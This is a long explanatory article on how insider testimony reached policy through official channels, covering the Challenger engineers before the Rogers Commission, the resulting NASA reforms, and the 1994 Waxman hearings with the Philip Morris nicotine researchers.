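# Hearings, commissions and lawsuits that turned insider testimony into policy, from Challenger and tobacco to AI

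## What does it take for an insider's testimony to change policy?

Insider testimony is evidence that current or former employees give to an official body about what their company makes or does. In the United States, engineers and scientists have testified to accident commissions, congressional committees and courts, and policy has sometimes changed afterward. NASA redesigned the space shuttle's boosters after such testimony, and cigarette companies accepted limits on their marketing in another case. Employees of AI companies have recently begun to testify too. Most internal warnings stay in memos and meetings, and the employer decides what to do about them.

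Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's solid-fuel booster rockets. After flights in which hot gas had burned past the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between booster segments, he inspected the rings. On 31 July 1985, in *Memo from R. M. Boisjoly to R. K. Lund* (Boisjoly, 1985), he warned the company's vice president of engineering that a joint could fail in flight, causing "a catastrophe of the highest order - loss of human life." Thiokol started a task force on the seals in August and put Boisjoly on it, but machine breakdowns and competing priorities delayed the tests he wanted, and the shuttle kept flying.

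On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Four weeks later Boisjoly read the memo aloud under oath to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. The commission reported in June. A week later President Reagan told NASA to carry out the recommendations and to explain within 30 days how it would do so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Asks NASA Report in 30 Days*.

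The oath alone doesn't explain why Boisjoly's 1986 testimony had more effect than his 1985 memo. Seven people had died in between, and his audience had also changed. He wrote the memo to an executive of the company whose product he was criticizing, but he testified to people who reported to the President, who could give NASA orders.

### Insiders, defectors and channels

An insider is a current or former employee with first-hand technical knowledge of a company's product or conduct. A defector is an insider who openly contradicts the employer's position, whether or not they have left the job. When Boisjoly wrote his memo, he was only an insider, because he sent his criticism up the company's own chain of command and a manager countersigned it. By the time he testified, he was a defector, though he still worked at Thiokol. Rogers began by asking him and Allen McDonald, the director of Thiokol's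 booster-motor project, whether they still worked there, and both said yes.

A channel is an official body or procedure that can receive an insider's evidence and through which that evidence can lead to a binding decision. A company ethics hotline doesn't qualify, because the evidence goes no further than the employer. A newspaper doesn't qualify either, though its reporting can prompt a channel to act. In February 1986 the New York Times published a story based on internal NASA documents about the O-rings, and Rogers promptly called NASA officials to a closed session. According to the Rogers Commission transcript, he told them that the inquiry was not adversarial and that he hoped they would volunteer what they knew. At that session, McDonald stood up and told the commissioners about an argument over cold weather on the night before the launch.

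### Four things a channel may supply

A hearing, lawsuit or other channel can help an insider in four ways. It can compel evidence, protect the speaker, create a public record and provide a remedy, but few channels do all four.

Compulsion matters because an insider rarely holds all the evidence. An engineer may remember a meeting whose minutes only the employer has. The usual tool is a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, with penalties for refusal. Witnesses often testify under oath, and a prosecutor can bring perjury charges against a sworn witness who lies. A lawsuit adds discovery, the stage in which each side can compel documents and sworn answers from the other. Much of discovery consists of depositions, in which witnesses give sworn testimony before trial with lawyers for both sides present.

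On 14 February, Rogers told a closed session of Thiokol and NASA staff that nobody needed to take an oath because this was an investigation, not a hearing. Partway through the first presentation, he changed his mind and swore in nine people from Thiokol. He explained to the Rogers Commission that other witnesses had already testified under oath and that the omission might "in retrospect look a little odd."

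Protection is harder to provide because an employer can retaliate in several ways. It may dismiss or sideline the insider, or sue for breach of a secrecy agreement or a non-disparagement clause. A secrecy agreement forbids current or former employees to disclose company information, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company even when it reveals no secret. A subpoena offers some protection because the witness can cite a legal duty to answer, though it leaves open how far that duty overrides a private contract.

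An insider who took part in wrongdoing also risks prosecution. "Use immunity" reduces that risk by barring the government from using compelled testimony, or anything it learns from it, against the witness in a criminal case, but it doesn't protect the witness from retaliation by an employer. *Proposed Legislation to Grant Additional Power to The President's Commission* (1983), a Justice Department opinion about a commission on organized crime, advised against seeking the power to grant this immunity for the commissioners.

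A public record lets reporters, other engineers, legislators and lawyers with related cases use evidence they did not hear in person. The Rogers Commission interviewed more than 160 people and put almost 6,300 documents, totaling over 122,000 pages, into its permanent archive, in addition to 2,800 pages of hearing transcript. Secrecy can also be useful, though it risks leaving a record that nobody outside the inquiry can read. The dispute over the launch first came out in a closed session, and the commissioners questioned the participants privately before questioning them in public.

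The remedy is the change that somebody can enforce. It may be a statute, a regulator's rule, a President's instruction to an agency, or an injunction, which is a judge's order to do something or stop doing it. It may also be a settlement, a contract that ends a lawsuit without a ruling on who was right. If a judge approves the settlement and turns it into a court order, a company that breaks its terms is also disobeying the court.

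### Who holds which powers

A US presidential commission investigates and recommends, so the Challenger commissioners could not order NASA to make changes. *Executive Order 12546* (Reagan, 1986) gave them 120 days to find the probable cause of the accident and propose corrective action. It directed the heads of federal agencies to supply any information the commissioners required, but it placed no such duty on private contractors such as Thiokol. It also contained no subpoena power and no protection for witnesses.

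Congress can give commissions stronger powers to gather evidence. According to the Justice Department's opinion, it voted subpoena power to the commission on President Kennedy's assassination in 1963 and to the commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979. A 2005 law, now part of the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, lets future commissions on spaceflight accidents issue subpoenas and administer oaths. Even with these powers, commissions can only make recommendations.

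Every standing committee of Congress can subpoena witnesses and documents, from private companies as well as from the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide by Congress's own research staff. Anyone who willfully refuses commits a misdemeanor that carries up to a year in prison. Because the power belongs to committees, a legislator who sympathizes with an insider cannot compel anybody alone, and most Senate chairs need the consent of the committee's senior member from the other party to issue a subpoena. Enforcement requires either the Justice Department to agree to prosecute or a judge to order the witness to comply.

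Lawyers for congressional committees can take depositions in private, which seems well suited to a nervous employee. The rules of the main House oversight committee let the witness bring a personal lawyer but keep out lawyers for anyone else, so an engineer could answer without the company's counsel listening. The Congressional Research Service thinks private sessions may also draw franker answers than public ones.

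A congressional committee cannot try or punish anyone. This limit came up in court in the 1920s, after senators investigating Attorney General Harry Daugherty demanded testimony from his brother, a private citizen. A district judge sided with the brother, reasoning that the senators were really putting the Attorney General on trial. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1927 because the testimony could help Congress to legislate. A committee's own way to remedy a problem is to propose a law, which then needs approval from both chambers and, usually, the President.

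Regulators can usually issue subpoenas too, but they have to go to court when a witness refuses. The Supreme Court said in 1894 that the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, could demand answers but could not fine or jail people for withholding them. The advantage of a regulator is that it can write binding rules without waiting for Congress to act again, provided a statute gives it authority over the product. Without that authority, it cannot write those rules, however strong the insider evidence is.

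Courts have the strongest remedies but the most restricted access, because they can act only in a dispute that somebody has a legal right to bring. In such a dispute, a judge can enforce a subpoena, jail a witness for contempt, issue an injunction or approve a settlement. Once a case is under way, discovery can produce much of the evidence before any trial. The US states that sued the cigarette companies in the 1990s settled before a jury had decided any of their cases, so an insider's evidence could affect the bargaining even if no juror heard it. The parties to a settlement may also agree to keep documents confidential, in which case the public gets the remedy but can't see the evidence in those documents.

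### Three cases and a test

Three American cases combined these powers in different ways. The Rogers Commission sat from February to June 1986 and heard testimony from the Challenger engineers. NASA grounded the shuttle, redesigned the booster joint and did not fly the shuttle again until September 1988.

In the spring of 1994 Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, led House hearings on the tobacco industry at which two former Philip Morris researchers testified. That Congress passed no tobacco law. The Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, lost it in the Supreme Court in 2000, and received it from Congress in 2009.

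State attorneys general, who can sue companies on behalf of their states, began suing the cigarette makers in 1994, the same year as the hearings. In November 1998, 46 states and the major companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which requires the companies to pay the states every year and restricts their advertising.

Reform that follows testimony is weak evidence that the testimony caused it, so each case needs the same five questions: who heard the insider, what the insider added to the evidence they already had, what decision followed, how long it took, and whether it lasted. The second question is usually the hardest to answer, because commissions, committees and courts also collect documents and outside expertise while they hear insiders.

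The Watergate investigation, a government case rather than a corporate one, shows clearly what an insider can add to an inquiry. In July 1973, following up a hint in another witness's testimony, the staff of a Senate select committee asked the official Alexander Butterfield about recordings. He confirmed that President Nixon taped conversations in the Oval Office, which meant that a record existed that could settle whose account of those conversations was true. The Congressional Research Service observes that the tapes might never have come to light if Congress had not already been investigating.

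The decision took about 13 months and depended on a criminal case. The senators sued for the tapes and lost, but a special prosecutor subpoenaed tapes for that case and won in the Supreme Court in July 1974. Nixon resigned on 9 August. A resignation is hard to reverse, but a regulation can be undone more easily, as the Food and Drug Administration learned in 2000.

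## How did the Rogers Commission use the Challenger engineers' testimony?

The Rogers Commission used the engineers' testimony mainly to find out how NASA had come to approve the launch. The commissioners had other evidence about the accident itself, including NASA's files on earlier O-ring damage and launch pictures that showed a plume of flame on the right-hand booster. But they lacked an account of the night before the launch, when engineers at Morton Thiokol advised against launching in the cold and the company's managers reversed that advice.

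### The dispute over cold weather

Thiokol shipped each booster to Florida in segments, which workers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center stacked. At each joint, a metal tongue on one segment fitted into a slot on the next, and two O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, closed the gap. At ignition, gas pressure had to push the first O-ring across its groove and squeeze it into the gap. The same pressure bent the metal and widened the gap, so the engineers wanted a seal within about a sixth of a second. After that, the second O-ring became a less and less reliable backup. Since December 1982, NASA had classed the joint as "Criticality 1," its label for a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

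Cold rubber is stiffer and springs back more slowly, and cold grease is thicker. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that sealing a joint with a cold O-ring was like pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. His best evidence came from a flight in January 1985, when the O-rings were at about 53°F, the coldest on any flight until then. He inspected the recovered boosters and found jet-black grease between the two O-rings, which meant hot gas had leaked past the first one.

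The weakness in Boisjoly's case was that a flight in October 1985 had also leaked, at 75°F. He argued that the colder flight had leaked much more, so temperature mattered. NASA's booster managers argued that leaks at both ends of the temperature range showed no clear pattern. Neither side had a test showing how fast an O-ring would seal a real, moving joint near freezing.

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a freezing night, and Thiokol calculated that Challenger's O-rings would be about 29°F at launch. At 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, its staff in Utah began a teleconference with NASA officials at Kennedy and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Robert Lund, the vice president who had received Boisjoly's 1985 memo, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F.

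George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, replied that he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight. Witnesses also remembered him asking whether he was supposed to wait until April, and he later accepted that he might have used some of those words.

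Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, who supervised work on the rocket cases, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason and two other managers agreed to recommend launching, and one of them, Joseph Kilminster, signed a fax saying so. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

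### 10 February: McDonald's disclosure

The commission first heard about the teleconference from NASA. In the closed session on 10 February, Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked about internal warnings on the joint. Marshall's director, William Lucas, then reminded Mulloy of a discussion with Thiokol close to the launch. Mulloy said Thiokol had wanted to point out that the temperatures were outside its experience. He said that after the discussion "we all concluded that there was no problem," and that Thiokol had sent a document confirming it.

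Mulloy had left out Thiokol's original advice. Allen McDonald, one of four Thiokol employees NASA had brought to its presentation, asked to add something after the commissioners had moved on to other topics. He said that Thiokol had recommended not launching below 53°F, and Rogers asked him to stand up and repeat it more loudly.

The commissioners already suspected the cold rubber before McDonald spoke. A few minutes earlier, the physicist Richard Feynman had asked NASA how quickly a cold O-ring springs back, and whether a slow one could let gas through. The next day Feynman demonstrated the effect at a public session by squeezing a piece of O-ring rubber in a clamp and putting it in ice water. The commissioners learned from McDonald that Thiokol's own experts had raised the danger before the launch, and that the company had then changed its position. He also had copies of the charts from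 both stages of the discussion.

McDonald couldn't explain the change, because he had been in Florida while his colleagues conferred in Utah. Rogers pointed out that other people had made the decision and said the commission needed to question them directly.

### 14 February: the engineers and managers in one room

Four days later the commission met with the Thiokol group and the NASA booster managers in a closed session at Kennedy. Alton Keel, the commission's executive director, began by reading McDonald's earlier testimony aloud, so the managers had to respond to it in front of McDonald.

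Mason told the Rogers Commission that the first recommendation had been the most cautious one possible in the time available. He said the managers had then reconsidered and found two reasons to go ahead. Tests had shown that an O-ring could still seal after losing about three times as much material as in the worst case so far, and the second O-ring was already in the right position if the first one failed. He conceded that they had no hard data on how quickly a cold O-ring would move, so the decision had become a matter of judgment.

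Rogers asked how many engineers had been on each side. Mason thought five or six had been against extending the range to colder temperatures, and Lund guessed from an informal poll that about as many had thought it acceptable. The managers had not polled everyone. Feynman then asked Lund to name the company's four best experts on seals, in order. Lund named Boisjoly, Thompson, Jack Kapp and Jerry Burns. Boisjoly and Thompson both said they had disagreed with the decision to launch. Kapp was absent, but Lund said Kapp had agreed with it. Lund didn't know what Burns thought.

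Feynman's question was useful because it gave more weight to the people who knew most about the seals. Two of the four experts opposed the launch, one reportedly supported it, and nobody present could speak for the fourth, so the result was less one-sided than the story of managers overruling all their engineers.

The session also showed how little of the argument had reached the people in charge of the launch. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program from the Johnson Space Center in Houston, said he had learned of the teleconference only after the accident. He believed the same was true of Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss at Marshall, said he had not told them because the cold broke no written launch rule, and Rogers called their ignorance "unbelievable."

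The astronaut Robert Crippen, who attended the session, said NASA had always required people to prove that a spacecraft was ready to fly, but he thought the agency had asked them this time to prove that it wasn't.

The commissioners then asked for every participant's private notes, including handwritten ones. NASA had ordered its contractors to lock up records connected with the accident, but an official warned that the order might not cover test results from earlier years. Aldrich agreed to have the contractors preserve those too.

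On 15 February Rogers announced that the process behind the launch decision might have been flawed, and asked NASA to keep anyone involved in it off the agency's internal investigation. Moore, who had been leading that investigation, was one of the officials who had approved the launch. Rogers's request was the first practical result of the engineers' evidence. It came five days after McDonald spoke and ten days before he and Boisjoly testified in public.

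### 25 February: rival accounts in public

The public hearing took place at the State Department. Keel's staff had built a timeline of the night before the launch and given it to every witness to correct. Rogers promised that anyone who felt unfairly criticized could reply promptly, and Mason testified right after McDonald at Thiokol's request.

McDonald told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had felt pressure from NASA. He said that in earlier reviews Marshall's managers had made him justify even minor defects before they would agree to fly, but this time they wanted proof that the booster was not ready. He also corrected press reports that his supervisor had overruled him, explaining that he himself had refused to sign the launch recommendation because he wanted the engineers in Utah to make the decision.

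After the teleconference, McDonald had given Mulloy and Reinartz three reasons to call off the launch: the cold O-rings, a storm driving away the booster recovery ships, and ice on the launch pad. He had also said he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. The NASA managers told him these problems were not his concern, but they would pass them on. Later he overheard part of a call to Aldrich about the ships and the ice. He heard nothing about O-rings and assumed he had missed that part.

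Other witnesses supported much of this account. Mulloy confirmed that he had discussed the recovery ships with Aldrich and had not mentioned the argument with Thiokol. Aldrich remembered a call about the ships and the launch pad.

McDonald's testimony was weaker on two points. The first was a remark he made during the teleconference, before Thiokol's managers went off the line. He had said that cold was bad for both O-rings but worse for the primary, since the secondary was already in position to seal. Hardy and Mason both took this as a point in favor of launching. McDonald insisted that he had meant it as something to check, but he admitted that he had never said at that stage that he opposed the launch.

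The testimony was also weak on who had asked Thiokol to reconsider. On 10 February McDonald said NASA had directed the company to reassess its data. Two weeks later he could not remember whether NASA had told it to or Thiokol had volunteered. Mulloy flatly denied giving any such direction. Mason played down how much the NASA officials' comments had influenced his thinking.

The best evidence of pressure came from Lund, who had voted for the launch and had no obvious reason to help the engineers' case. He said that Marshall had always made Thiokol defend its readiness to fly, but that on this evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and the company couldn't do it. Lund said he had recognized the change only several days later.

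Boisjoly described the same reversal. He also said he had heard no engineer speak in favor of launching, before or after the managers conferred. When Feynman questioned him, he agreed he had looked for proof that the seal would fail and had not found it. He accepted that managers had a right to decide after hearing an engineer's advice. These concessions make him more believable, but they also show that his warning was a judgment about an untested risk, which a manager could reject without ignoring any conclusive test.

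### How the commission reached its findings

The commissioners could check witnesses' accounts against the charts that Thiokol had faxed to NASA, Kilminster's signed recommendation, handwritten notes and the paperwork from NASA's formal launch reviews. Mulloy, for example, testified that everyone at NASA had known about the O-ring concern because it was in the review records. The Rogers Commission checked several inches of readiness documents for the flight and found no mention of the concern.

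The records also showed that Mulloy had placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters in July 1985. This was a formal warning that NASA had to resolve or waive before each flight, and he had waived it six times in a row before Challenger. Moore and Aldrich had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

Witnesses from NASA's Marshall center also disagreed with each other. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, supported the Thiokol engineers. He testified that he had understood from an earlier call that Thiokol wanted a delay, and that he had advised Reinartz to alert Aldrich. Reinartz said he had heard only questions that needed study, and he acknowledged that the decision not to take the matter higher had been his.

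The commission's June report treated the physical cause and the decision to launch as separate matters. It blamed the explosion on the failure of a joint in the right booster, a conclusion that rested on photographs, wreckage and tests. On the decision, it reached four findings:

- The process was seriously flawed, and the launch might not have happened when it did if managers had clearly reported the growing doubts about the joint.
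- NASA had waived launch constraints at the expense of safety, with no system that forced every level of management to consider them.
- Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves and try to solve them internally.
- Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "at the urging of Marshall" and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

Of the findings, the fourth relies most on the engineers' testimony. Its wording on pressure seems about right, since the evidence of urging was much stronger than the evidence of an order. It should have included more about the disagreement among the engineers, given Lund's report about Kapp.

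The commission also thought it "highly unlikely" that fully informed officials would have launched. Lucas and the launch director, Gene Thomas, both said they would have objected to the launch or stopped it, but they said so after seven people had died, when it would have been hard to say anything else. Aldrich had answered more carefully on 14 February. He said he would have reviewed the question in detail but could not say what he would have decided.

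### Which recommendations depended on the engineers?

The commission made nine recommendations. The engineers' evidence bore directly on two of them and helped to support three more.

| Recommendation | Role of the engineers' evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Redesign the booster joint, with oversight by an outside expert panel | Large: they explained the effects of cold and timing, though physical evidence identified the joint |
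| 2. Strengthen central management of the shuttle and bring in more astronauts | Partial: their dispute exposed the break in the reporting line |
| 3. Review all critical parts and hazards | Partial: NASA's own records supplied most of the case |
| 4. Create a safety office that reports to the head of NASA | Partial: nobody had invited a safety official to the teleconference |
| 5. Improve communication, end Marshall's isolation and record launch reviews | Large: the teleconference was the main example |
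| 6. Improve brakes, tires and landing safety | None |
| 7. Study crew escape and ways to abort a launch | None |
| 8. Set a flight rate that NASA's resources can support | Small: schedules and budgets mattered more |
| 9. Improve maintenance and the supply of spare parts | None |

NASA had started work on the recommended joint redesign before the accident. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission in February that he had begun ordering thicker steel forgings in July 1985, so that machinists could add a metal lip to limit the joint's movement. He expected the first parts in August 1986. In the meantime, NASA had planned to keep flying the old joint, based on a review that called the lack of a good second seal "most critical" but also judged it safe to continue. Feynman remarked how terrible those two statements looked side by side.

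The idea of a better joint predated the engineers' testimony, but the accident and the inquiry that followed ended the plan to keep flying the old joint until the new one was ready. NASA and Thiokol added the metal lip, a third O-ring, heaters, and a new insulation seal in place of the putty that had shielded the old O-rings. A panel from the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the design, and Thiokol tested it in full-size motor firings.

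NASA also set up a headquarters office for safety, reliability and quality in July 1986, and moved control of the shuttle program from Houston to Washington, where Aldrich took charge of it. Crippen, who had objected to the reversed burden of proof, became responsible for final launch preparations at Kennedy. Shuttle flights resumed with Discovery on 29 September 1988, 32 months after the accident.

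### What happened to McDonald and Boisjoly

On 2 May 1986, in another closed session, McDonald and Boisjoly told the commission that Thiokol had changed their jobs. McDonald had lost his role running the booster-motor project. Boisjoly said the company had cut him off from NASA and from the work on the new joint, although Lund had named him its leading seal expert. Thiokol's executives denied punishing anyone.

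Rogers told the company he was angry, but he had no power to restore either man's job, and the commission could offer them only publicity. Members of Congress had more leverage because Thiokol depended on NASA's business. Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced a resolution to deny the company future NASA contracts unless it reversed the demotions.

Thiokol then put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. He later became a vice president and stayed with the company until he retired in 2001. Markey's resolution and the bad publicity together got Thiokol to give him the redesign job, which the commission could not do by itself, though their separate effects are hard to tell apart.

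Boisjoly gave the commission similar evidence but, unlike his colleague, did not recover his career at Thiokol. He went on medical leave in the summer of 1986 and never returned to his old work. He sued the company without success and later lectured on engineering ethics. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for scientific freedom and responsibility.

### A different diagnosis from Congress

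The House Committee on Science and Technology held its own hearings and reported in October 1986. It agreed with the Rogers Commission that the joint had caused the accident, but disagreed about why NASA had kept flying with it. The Commission had stressed poor communication, while the committee thought the basic problem was years of bad technical decisions by senior people at NASA and Thiokol, who had known enough about the joint to act.

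McDonald's testimony gives the House committee's view some support. He told the Rogers Commission that he had briefed NASA headquarters on the joint on 19 August 1985, five months before the accident. That briefing included the chart showing that the second seal became less reliable as the joint opened. Headquarters therefore knew about the general weakness, even if Moore and Aldrich did not know about the argument over cold on the night before the launch.

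Both diagnoses can be partly right, but they call for different reforms. If the problem was that warnings didn't reach senior officials, NASA needed better reporting lines. If those officials had heard the general warning and accepted the risk, NASA also needed someone with the knowledge and authority to overrule them. The new safety office could have filled that role if it had real power over the shuttle program.

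### How long the reforms lasted

With the new joint, the shuttle made 110 more flights before NASA retired it in 2011, and no booster joint failed on any of them.

The changes to NASA's organization held up less well. In 1996 the agency moved control of the shuttle program back from Washington to Houston, partly undoing the arrangement it had adopted after Challenger. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its left wing during launch.

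In August 2003, the independent Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA's headquarters safety office set policy and gave advice but did not directly control safety work in the shuttle program. The safety staff who did that work depended on the program for much of their funding, which made it harder for them to challenge its managers. In the board's view, NASA had never given its safety organization the independence that the Rogers Commission intended.

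The board also found a close parallel to the teleconference. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing from military cameras or satellites, but shuttle managers did not obtain them. The managers wanted evidence of serious damage first, and the engineers needed the pictures to assess the damage. NASA's engineers again had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, seventeen years after Lund and Boisjoly described that problem under oath.

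## What did the 1994 Waxman hearings achieve by freeing two Philip Morris researchers to speak?

The Rogers Commission only had to ask the Challenger engineers to talk, but Henry Waxman's House subcommittee had a harder time hearing from Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele. The two had studied nicotine for Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette maker. Both had signed secrecy agreements, and the company had already threatened DeNoble for breaking his. At a hearing in April 1994, Philip Morris gave in and agreed to let them speak, and they testified two weeks later.

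The researchers' evidence helped the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) argue that cigarette companies sold nicotine as a drug, but the Supreme Court struck down the agency's resulting rule.

### How the rats took nicotine

DeNoble was an experimental psychologist who had studied alcohol addiction in rats and monkeys. Philip Morris hired him in April 1980 to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, where Mele worked with him on all its projects. In *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, a sworn statement for a later federal lawsuit, DeNoble explained that the company wanted a nicotine analogue, a slightly altered molecule that would keep nicotine's rewarding effect on the brain without straining the heart. With a good one, Philip Morris could sell a safer cigarette that people still wanted to smoke.

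DeNoble tested several hundred analogues that the company's chemists had made. He used ordinary nicotine to develop a reliable test of whether a rat found a substance rewarding. His team operated on each rat so that a pump could deliver a drug into its vein, then put the rat in a chamber with two levers, only one of which started the pump. If a rat pressed that lever more often and kept doing so, the researchers called the drug a reinforcer.

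Other scientists had already reported that rats would give themselves nicotine, but they had used food to encourage the animals, which made it hard to separate the nicotine's effect from the food's. DeNoble's team got rats to press a lever for nicotine alone by delivering each dose in three or four seconds instead of eleven to thirteen. When the researchers cut the dose, the rats pressed more often.

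The team then gave some rats mecamylamine, a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, and those rats did not take nicotine. Other rats received hexamethonium, which blocks them in the rest of the body but not in the brain, and they kept pressing. The comparison showed that the reward came from nicotine's action on the brain. DeNoble thought the study had used 18 rats, a large number for this kind of work, in which researchers compare the same animal under different conditions.

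These results did not prove that nicotine was addictive. DeNoble called it a weak reinforcer because rats would not work as hard for it as for cocaine or amphetamine. Alcohol is also a weak reinforcer in rats, so this may be weak evidence about people. He had written memos telling managers that a reinforcer was not necessarily addictive. When his team stopped giving nicotine to rats that had received it regularly, their behavior did not change. At the time, scientists considered withdrawal symptoms a classic sign of drug dependence, so this result suited the company. DeNoble's manager, Jim Charles, singled it out in a memo recommending DeNoble's promotion, and it was the only study that DeNoble remembered the company encouraging him to publish.

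Another experiment, designed by Mele, showed that rats developed tolerance to nicotine, so that over time they needed more of it for the same effect. The team also found that acetaldehyde, another chemical in cigarette smoke, was a reinforcer, and that low doses of nicotine and acetaldehyde together had a stronger effect than the sum of each alone. DeNoble said that executives in New York wanted to know which ratio worked best, and that preliminary data pointed to equal amounts. He did not know whether Philip Morris had ever used the finding in a cigarette.

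### The withdrawn paper and the closed laboratory

In the fall of 1982, DeNoble asked for permission to publish the lever-pressing study. The company agreed in January 1983, the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted the paper after peer review, and the editor scheduled it for September. In July, Charles and the research director, Thomas Osdene, told DeNoble to withdraw it. DeNoble could not later recall the exact reason, but he thought Charles had said that the work was sensitive and the timing was wrong.

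The company was already concerned about litigation. Lawyers had spent about six months of 1983 in the laboratory copying its documents, and managers told the staff that the industry faced the threat of lawsuits. Earlier, when DeNoble presented his work in New York, Ross Millhiser, a senior executive, had asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever." In November 1983, Shep Pollack, whom DeNoble believed to be the company's president, watched the rats and asked whether the result meant that nicotine was addictive. A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer. The wording of these exchanges comes from DeNoble's memory some twenty years later, though he named Mele as another witness to Pollack's visit.

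On 5 April 1984, Charles praised the laboratory's work and then told DeNoble to shut it down and kill the animals. DeNoble remembered being told that the research was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. When he went back the following week to open a safe, the equipment and data were gone. He stayed on the payroll while he looked for another job.

DeNoble's secrecy agreement had no end date. He asked Philip Morris in 1985 for permission to publish, and Osdene refused. The next year, without asking again, he and Mele presented their research at two scientific meetings and sent two papers to *Psychopharmacology*. Eric Taussig, a company lawyer, wrote to DeNoble after each talk. In the second letter, dated 10 September 1986, Taussig warned that any further breach "will result in action being taken."

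DeNoble phoned Taussig to tell him about the two papers, and Taussig was furious. The paper on the part of the brain that nicotine affected had already gone to press, but DeNoble withdrew the lever-pressing study for the second time in three years. It had still not appeared in a journal when he testified in the federal lawsuit. Philip Morris had kept it from being published without having to ask a judge whether the agreement was enforceable.

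### How the study came out first

The hearings had an effect before anyone testified at them. The FDA had been looking at cigarettes, rather reluctantly, since the early 1990s. When an employee first raised the idea with David Kessler, the agency's commissioner, he thought the man was crazy, and some of his colleagues feared that the industry would go after the FDA's budget. Kessler (2004), in *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. David A. Kessler*, dated the start of the formal investigation to 28 February 1994. Members of Congress had just asked the FDA to testify about whether cigarette companies intended nicotine to act as a drug, and he called his staff together that afternoon.

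FDA investigators contacted DeNoble at about the same time, and he told them he had signed a secrecy agreement. In March he met with Waxman's staff, and in early April with Kessler and a Waxman aide. Even attending these meetings carried some risk, because Philip Morris had not yet released him from the agreement.

The lever-pressing study reached Congress before DeNoble testified. More than a decade earlier, while still at Philip Morris, he had sent a draft for comment to Jack Henningfield, a scientist he knew from the University of Minnesota. This left a copy outside the company's control. By 1994 Henningfield was at the National Institute on Drug Abuse and was helping the FDA understand nicotine. The agency probably got the manuscript from him.

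On 25 March, Kessler (1994), in *Statement on Nicotine-Containing Cigarettes*, told Waxman's subcommittee that manufacturers might be controlling nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted. He also said that a company had suppressed a nicotine study in 1983. Six days later, Waxman named Philip Morris as the company at a news conference and handed out copies of the study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says*.

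The journal's former editor, Herbert Barry, then confirmed that the company had forced DeNoble to withdraw the paper. He told reporters he had kept quiet because he considered the matter confidential, but agreed to confirm the facts when the FDA and Waxman approached him, according to the Deseret News' *Firm Forced Withdrawal of '83 Study on Nicotine*. Barry had never worked for Philip Morris, yet he didn't feel free to speak until an official inquiry approached him.

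Philip Morris denied suppressing the research. It said it had never sought an injunction against publication and knew of only one case in which DeNoble had skipped its review process. This was a poor answer to what happened in 1983, when the company stopped the paper even though it had passed that review.

Some of the company's critics overstated their case too. The Deseret News wrongly reported that the Philip Morris researchers had concluded that nicotine was addictive. Henningfield said the paper's withdrawal had set the field back by at least six years. That estimate is hard to check, since other scientists had already shown that nicotine could be a reinforcer. DeNoble contributed a cleaner test and better evidence that the brain was responsible.

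By 1994 the study was no longer very important as science, because the Surgeon General had declared nicotine addictive in 1988. It mattered mostly as evidence of what Philip Morris had known. According to notes reproduced in SourceWatch's *Privileged and Confidential Presentation to the Board*, a company lawyer warned the board on 30 March, the day before Waxman's news conference, that an FDA finding of addiction could make jurors more skeptical of the industry's main defense, which was that people chose to smoke.

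### The chief executives testify

Waxman invited the heads of seven tobacco companies to testify. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the subcommittee, said he would support a subpoena if they refused. All seven testified under oath on 14 April.

Wyden asked each of them whether he believed that nicotine was not addictive. Six said they did. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds started to say that cigarettes did not meet the classic definition of addiction, but Wyden cut him off and counted it as the same answer. The transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco* also records William Campbell, the president of Philip Morris USA, denying that the company had suppressed the rat study. He said that the scientist concerned had published two full papers and five abstracts on related questions, and that the manuscript did not conclude that nicotine was addictive and had reported no physical dependence.

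Campbell was right about the manuscript's conclusion, but the list of other publications didn't disprove the charge of suppression. The company had stopped this paper after approving it. It had also refused permission for DeNoble's study of nicotine's effects on the brain, which appeared in 1986 only because the journal had already sent it to press.

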